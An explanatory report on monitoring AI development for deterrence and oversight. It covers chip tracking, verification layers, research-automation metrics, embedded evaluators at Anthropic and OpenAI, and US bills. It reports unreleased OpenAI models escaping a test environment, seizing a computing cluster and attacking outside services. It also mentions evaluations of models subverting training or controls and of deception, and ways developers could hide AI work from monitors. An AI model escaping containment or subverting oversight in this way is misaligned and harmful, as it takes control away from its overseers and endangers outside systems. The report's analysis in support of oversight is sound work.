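In the podcast interview *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks argued that physical traces can expose a large AI project. Satellites would reveal a trillion-dollar data centre in the desert, and people would notice if several hundred top researchers disappeared. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that leading AI projects need data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. They also point to espionage, because they consider security at most AI companies remarkably lax and think foreign spies have a good chance of learning what goes on inside.

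The physical part of this argument is sound, but it only addresses whether a huge project could be kept secret. Companies have since built gigawatt-scale data centres openly for commercial reasons, and a rival would need spies to find out whether anyone was using one to build superintelligence.

AI Frontiers published the best-known critique of MAIM's assumptions about observation in August 2025, in a magazine that Hendrycks himself edits. It makes four objections:

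- Chips and data centres are poor guides to progress, as DeepSeek's R1 showed.
- A breakthrough could come faster than a rival can detect it and respond.
- Research takes place at many laboratories and sites, which stretches intelligence agencies.
- Spying can itself provoke a crisis, partly because spies who monitor a project could also steal from it.

The critique describes a scenario for each kind of mistake. In one, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that China is racing ahead, when the chips are for a nationwide cloud service. The United States sabotages the harmless project, and China retaliates. In the other, American agencies miss an important new AI design and do nothing, and China gets superintelligence first. A state that fears the second mistake enough may attack on weak evidence.

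Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but reply that this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. That fairly answers the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it doesn't show that rivals can monitor each other well enough for deterrence to work. For that, Hendrycks and Khoja rely partly on agreements to share information and allow inspections, which states would have more reason to accept under the threat of sabotage.

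*Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that MAIM's use of threats to secure inspections is circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish something it can't detect without those inspections. The paper is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

The two sides also disagree about timing. Hendrycks suggested fully automated AI research as a line that states should not cross, and said it would probably take months and be "discernible". He and Khoja cite projections of months to years between that point and superintelligence. MIRI replies that it could go much faster. MIRI also argues that research becomes automated gradually, so there may be no clear moment to act.

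The evidence from 2026 supports part of each argument. The share of Anthropic's research that Claude led took six months to reach 26%, which is slow enough for a rival to respond if it can see the change happening. But the rise was gradual, with no obvious threshold, and outsiders know of it only because the company published its estimate.

Parshall gives a simple formula for how good detection has to be. A rational state will hold back only if:

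chance of being caught > gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

The gain is what a state wins by cheating undetected, and the penalty is what it loses if caught. If the two are equal, a 50% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. If the gain is nine times the penalty, the chance must be 90%, and at 99 times it must be 99%. MIRI argues that states may see superintelligence as a route to lasting dominance, while sabotage would probably only delay them. On that view the gain is enormous and the penalty modest, so even the nuclear inspectors' 90% could be too low.

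Caution about false alarms makes deterrence harder. In the invented example, requiring two tests to agree cut the chance of catching a real facility from 90% to 81%. By Parshall's formula, an 81% chance would deter a state only if its gain was no more than about four times the penalty. Half of the sites that both tests flagged were still innocent, which is far too many for a government choosing targets.

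Mowshowitz notes in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that states weighing preventive attacks have both missed real threats and attacked over false ones, and that North Korea correctly bet nobody would stop it from building nuclear weapons. He doubts that rivals would recognise an attempt at superintelligence in time, or be sure enough to act.

Mazarr, a researcher at RAND, similarly argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that intelligence on a rival's progress is unlikely to be reliable enough to justify starting a war. He repeats a warning from another RAND publication, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), that MAIM could produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

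MIRI proposes that states instead restrict activities that outsiders can see, such as making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centres. The signals are much better suited to monitoring these activities, but states would also have to restrict a great deal of harmless computing, and MIRI accepts that this would delay some of AI's benefits.

Mazarr would rather have states make their own AI projects harder to destroy and promise not to attack each other's. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes deterring conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. A government that could survive a rival's breakthrough would have less reason to attack on a false alarm. But Mazarr's suggestions include hiding and dispersing AI infrastructure, which would make it harder for outsiders to tell what was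 being built.

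## What weakens this monitoring, and what could strengthen it?

A developer can make its AI infrastructure harder to monitor by dispersing it, using smaller sites, buying through intermediaries, generating its own power or running AI work behind an innocent-looking business. Honest companies do most of these things for commercial reasons, so none of them proves an intent to hide. A developer could also split computing work to stay below a legal limit, though Parshall's estimates suggest that a government inspecting its own territory could probably detect a large training run divided this way.

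| Weakness | Published remedy | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Small or dispersed sites are hard to see | Track chips from the factory and inspect declared sites | Finding chips sold before tracking began |
| Intermediaries hide the real buyer | A registry of chips and their owners | Checking that the chips are where the registry puts them |
| On-site generation leaves no utility record | Air permits, heat images and chip counts | Learning how busy the site is |
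| An ordinary business provides cover | Random inspections and whistleblowers | Visiting many innocent sites |
| A known site can change its work unnoticed | Sensors on power and networks | Telling research from other AI work |
| Better software needs no new hardware | Company metrics and assessors inside companies | Relying on evidence that the company controls |
| Automated laboratories serve many customers | Customer checks by cloud laboratories | Reaching laboratories that own their robots |

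### Keeping track of the chips

Scher and Thiergart prefer following chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because only a few companies make the chips. In the simplest version of their approach, countries declare their data centres, and international inspectors visit to count the chips and install cameras that would show anyone taking chips away. Monitors at the factories record new chips before they can go missing. This version could start as soon as governments agreed to let the inspectors in, because it needs no new technology.

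A chip registry would record which chips exist, who has them and where they are. This would help inspectors trace chips that pass through intermediaries such as Megaspeed. About 50,000 of the Nvidia chips it reportedly imported are still unaccounted for. A registry would list each chip's serial number and last known owner, whom an inspector could question. But someone would have to check the entries. In the Supermicro case, the defendants allegedly showed auditors non-working replicas of servers, which could also fool an inspector who only counted boxes.

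A more technical approach is to verify each chip's location remotely. Servers in known places send the chip a message and time its reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be more than about 1,500 kilometres away, and timings from several servers can narrow down its location. The chip signs its reply with a secret key. Anyone who extracted the key could fake the location, so Scher and Thiergart think chips probably need better protection before overseers can rely on this method.

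Chips bought before tracking began are a problem for both approaches, but their share of the world's AI computing capacity will shrink over time. That capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to November 2026, and at that rate today's chips would make up only about 15% of it after two years. However, a secret facility built from them would be just as powerful then as now, and better algorithms could make it more useful.

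### Checking what the chips are doing

Baker and colleagues divide verification into checking the work that operators declare and ruling out undeclared work. Power sensors can help reveal undeclared work at known sites, but network taps give a closer view by intercepting the data that passes between chips, which an overseer's computer can check against the operator's declaration.

Scher and Thiergart also suggest limiting the connections between chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast connections within the group but only a slow one to the outside. The slow connection could carry text to users, but not the huge volume of updates that chips exchange when they train a large model together. This would need only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors wouldn't have to see any code.

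But the limit would do little to slow AI-driven research. AI research agents mostly read and write text, which the slow connection can carry, and many experiments would fit inside one group. Half the inventions on Barnett's list needed no more than eight H100s, a sixteenth of a 128-chip group.

Another proposal is to put a secure processor beside each AI chip. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with the declared work, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. In 2026 IFP (the Institute for Progress, an American think tank) still judged that no technology for verifying AI computing was mature. Even by optimistic measures, it found barely 50 people worldwide working on the technical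 problems.

### Six overlapping layers

Baker and colleagues combine these technologies with evidence from people. They describe six layers of verification and argue that any one layer, if complete, could verify an agreement by itself, with the others as backup.

| Layer | What it does | How ready it is | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep protected records of their work | Some versions are common; stronger ones need new designs | Overseers may not trust the chip's supplier, and old chips may need replacing |
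| Network taps | Devices compare data passing between chips with the declared work | Needs development | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware near the chips |
| Power and other physical sensors | Sensors help check whether declared work adds up to the total | Needs development | Overseers need secure equipment and good estimates of normal use |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Ready to set up | The people involved may be few and loyal |
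| Interviews | Interviewers look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | Little preparation needed | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies gather evidence with or without cooperation | Already exists | Other countries can't easily check the evidence |

Satellite images are not one of the six. Baker and colleagues regard them as a less robust supplement.

The overlap helps more if the layers fail independently. If each of the six layers had an independent 50% chance of catching a violation, at least one would catch it 98% of the time. But Baker and colleagues call the layers only "largely independent", and some share weak points. Network taps and physical sensors both need trusted computers to analyse their data, while whistleblowing and interviews both depend on people who know about the violation. In the extreme case, the taps and sensors would always succeed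 or fail together, and so would the three layers that rely on people and intelligence. That would leave three independent chances, and the likelihood of catching the violation would fall to 88%.

Governments could set up the layers that rely on people sooner than the others. A whistleblower programme lets staff report specific kinds of violation without making the information public, and protects them from retaliation. Whistleblowers could also reveal developments that leave no new physical trace, such as AI systems suddenly finding much better algorithms for the same chips.

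However, automation could make whistleblowing less effective. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that companies may need far fewer researchers as AI takes over their work. A project that once needed hundreds of people might then have only a handful of potential witnesses, all close to the company's leaders.

Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Their plan also covers only work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months, which leaves out many small experiments.

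### What carries over from nuclear safeguards

Countries declare nuclear material and facilities to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its inspectors compare the records with their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits. Inspectors could do much the same with AI chips, because few factories make the leading ones, just as few plants enrich uranium, and these bottlenecks make monitoring easier. Baker and colleagues add that an AI agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as nuclear non-proliferation rules do.

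The IAEA also learned that inspecting declared sites is not enough. Before 1991 its inspectors regularly visited nuclear facilities in Iraq without uncovering the country's secret weapons programme. Many countries have since accepted an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access. IFP wants American intelligence agencies to track foreign AI computing, much as they already support the IAEA by tracking the material for nuclear weapons.

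Other parts of the nuclear inspection system are harder to apply to AI. Uranium enrichment leaves tiny particles that inspectors can collect on a cloth long afterwards, but a finished computation leaves no comparable trace unless the computer kept a trustworthy record. Nuclear material also has relatively few legitimate users, while companies and universities use millions of AI chips for ordinary work.

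The amount worth monitoring also changes much faster in AI than in nuclear monitoring. The IAEA has long treated eight kilograms of plutonium as a significant quantity, roughly the amount at which it can't rule out that someone could build a bomb. By the estimate Lermen uses, the computing needed for a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a project that needs 10,000 chips today would need only 1,250 in two years, well below the size at which satellite searches have worked.

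### Customer checks at cloud laboratories

The operator of a cloud laboratory is best placed to check how it is used. The operator could confirm each customer's identity and purpose before running an experiment, much as DNA suppliers do. Operators already discuss the work with new customers, so a formal requirement would mainly make these checks more consistent.

These checks could stop someone from using another organisation's robots for dangerous work, but, like DNA screening, they would rarely reveal a fast capability gain. They would also miss companies that use their own robots.

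### Numbers that companies could report

Overseers who want to know how fast research is moving need information from inside the company. In March 2026 Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics, one of which is the capital share of research spending:

capital share = computing costs for research ÷ total research spending × 100

As AI takes over more work, spending should shift from salaries to computing. A company that spends $3 billion on computing and $1 billion on staff and everything else has a capital share of 75%. If its computing bill doubles, the share rises to 86%. But a larger training run or higher chip prices would also raise the share.

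A breakdown of the company's computing use by training, experiments, its own AI agents and outside customers would help distinguish these explanations. If the agents' share grew relative to the customers' share, automation would be a more likely explanation than a growing business. The breakdown would also reveal whether the company was moving chips from customers to research, which outsiders can't currently see. Companies probably track this closely already, but Chan and colleagues rate it as highly sensitive because competitors could learn a lot from it.

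Outsiders can estimate staff numbers more easily, for example from LinkedIn, but the numbers are ambiguous because a company might need fewer researchers as AI improves, or it might hire more for the tasks AI still can't do. Other metrics include which actions AI systems are allowed to take without human approval, and incidents in which they try to subvert the research.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that many of their metrics would show automation only after it had happened. If one human task was holding up all the others, automating it could greatly accelerate progress while barely changing those metrics. Companies might also understate automation for fear of government intervention.

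Governments could protect trade secrets by collecting the most sensitive metrics confidentially, perhaps as industry-wide totals. But totals can hide a change at one company. If four companies used equal amounts of AI internally and one doubled its use, the total would rise by only 25%.

It is also unclear what overseers should do when a metric rises. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, note that Anthropic and OpenAI both publish some figures on automation, but neither has proposed levels at which those figures would trigger limits. Bodkin and colleagues suggest something like an oral exam, in which an independent auditor chooses a piece of research and the people responsible have to explain it without help from AI. If they can't, they would have to stop developing it until they can. This gives companies a clear rule,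 but it tests how well people understand the research rather than how fast capability is rising.

### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

METR's assessment of Anthropic shows how much more people can learn from inside a company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over 11 weeks, held about 15 interviews, and reviewed data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

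The evaluators could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how two versions of Anthropic's August risk report differed. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two.

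METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". A factor of two matters because Anthropic has defined a threshold for automated research as compressing two years of past progress into one.

Readers still can't check most of this themselves. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment, though METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the missing evidence. Even with full access, researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of much of the redacted evidence, because it had several plausible interpretations.

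Anthropic has since announced terms that should let METR publish more. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) reported on 15 October that METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives the details. Six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can't veto their reports and can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture details. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

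METR started work on its November assessment two months before this announcement, so later reports will be a better test of how much the new terms let it publish.

OpenAI's arrangements are more limited. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

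Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models try to subvert their training or the controls on them. Apollo Research may publicly explain the limits on its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception. Both projects could uncover important safety problems, but neither is designed to measure how much AI is accelerating research.

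NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the programme appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that it falls short of the promise, but welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them.

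Even restricted access can reveal problems that tests of finished models would miss. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including the AI platform Hugging Face. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught this problem, because it arose much earlier in development. But Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that even with access, assessors may achieve little if they have too few resources or companies ignore their findings.

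### Proposals in Washington

These arrangements are voluntary, and American law requires much less. California and New York require leading AI companies to publish safety frameworks that cover models used internally. According to IFP, neither state requires disclosures specifically about automated research, and neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face incident. California does protect whistleblowers who reasonably believe that a company's activities create a catastrophic danger or break the law.

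IFP lists three federal bills that would go further:

- The FRONTIER Act would require developers to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- The AI Incident Reporting Act would require reports on unreleased models, including any that show, without prompting, that they can substantially accelerate or automate AI research.
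- The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would strengthen protection for people who report AI security weaknesses, violations of the law or dangers to the public.

The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), the bill was still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. By comparison, Anthropic estimates that the share of its research led by Claude rose from under 1% to 26% in six months.

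IFP also wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, to place staff inside the companies. IFP thinks CAISI needs a budget of at least $84 million a year. CAISI would also lead a consortium with industry to develop verification technology. The consortium would provide shared test hardware, because a single advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and would eventually help build a data centre whose work outsiders could verify.

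One of IFP's proposed competitions would give each team a small computing cluster and have the teams make mock agreements about how to use the clusters. Teams could win prizes by breaking an agreement without getting caught, or by proving that another team had broken one. This would expose weaknesses before governments relied on the technology in a real agreement.

IFP expects that until then, governments would have to rely heavily on intelligence agencies. It recommends that American agencies develop ways to monitor computing in other countries without their consent, using human sources, intercepted communications, satellite and infrared images, and chip supply records. It also wants a joint team focused on China that could warn when AI development there posed an imminent risk. These measures could give the American government earlier warning, but other governments might not believe conclusions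 based on secret evidence.

### What stronger monitoring would cost

Stronger monitoring could expose trade secrets. Someone who could see how a company trained its models might help a competitor catch up, which is why Anthropic redacted so much of METR's evidence. IFP describes a possible solution in which a trusted AI system inspects the sensitive information, reports only whether the company has kept an agreement, and then has its memory wiped. Like the other verification technologies, this approach is not yet mature.

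Monitoring research can also mean monitoring people. Chan and colleagues suggest software that uses AI to categorise what is on researchers' screens, to learn how they divide their time between their own work and supervising AI, but recognise that staff may object on privacy grounds. The records of cloud companies and laboratories also contain information about their customers, most of whom have nothing to do with the research that worries overseers.

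International inspections raise questions of sovereignty, because a government that lets foreign inspectors into its data centres risks exposing military or commercial work. Scher and Thiergart expect such inspections to be politically difficult. They point out that fewer governments would need to agree if export controls kept AI chips concentrated in a few countries, but the other countries would then have less access to computing. Baker and colleagues warn that monitoring could concentrate power, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

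The burden on ordinary laboratories depends largely on where overseers set the threshold. A rule that applied only to projects using thousands of chips for months would not affect most universities and small companies. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a limit of 16 H100-equivalents for unmonitored sites, which would affect many more of them.

A basic customer check at laboratories that use robots need not cost much, judging by the cost of checking customers who order DNA. Investigating every unexplained change in a laboratory's orders would be far more burdensome.
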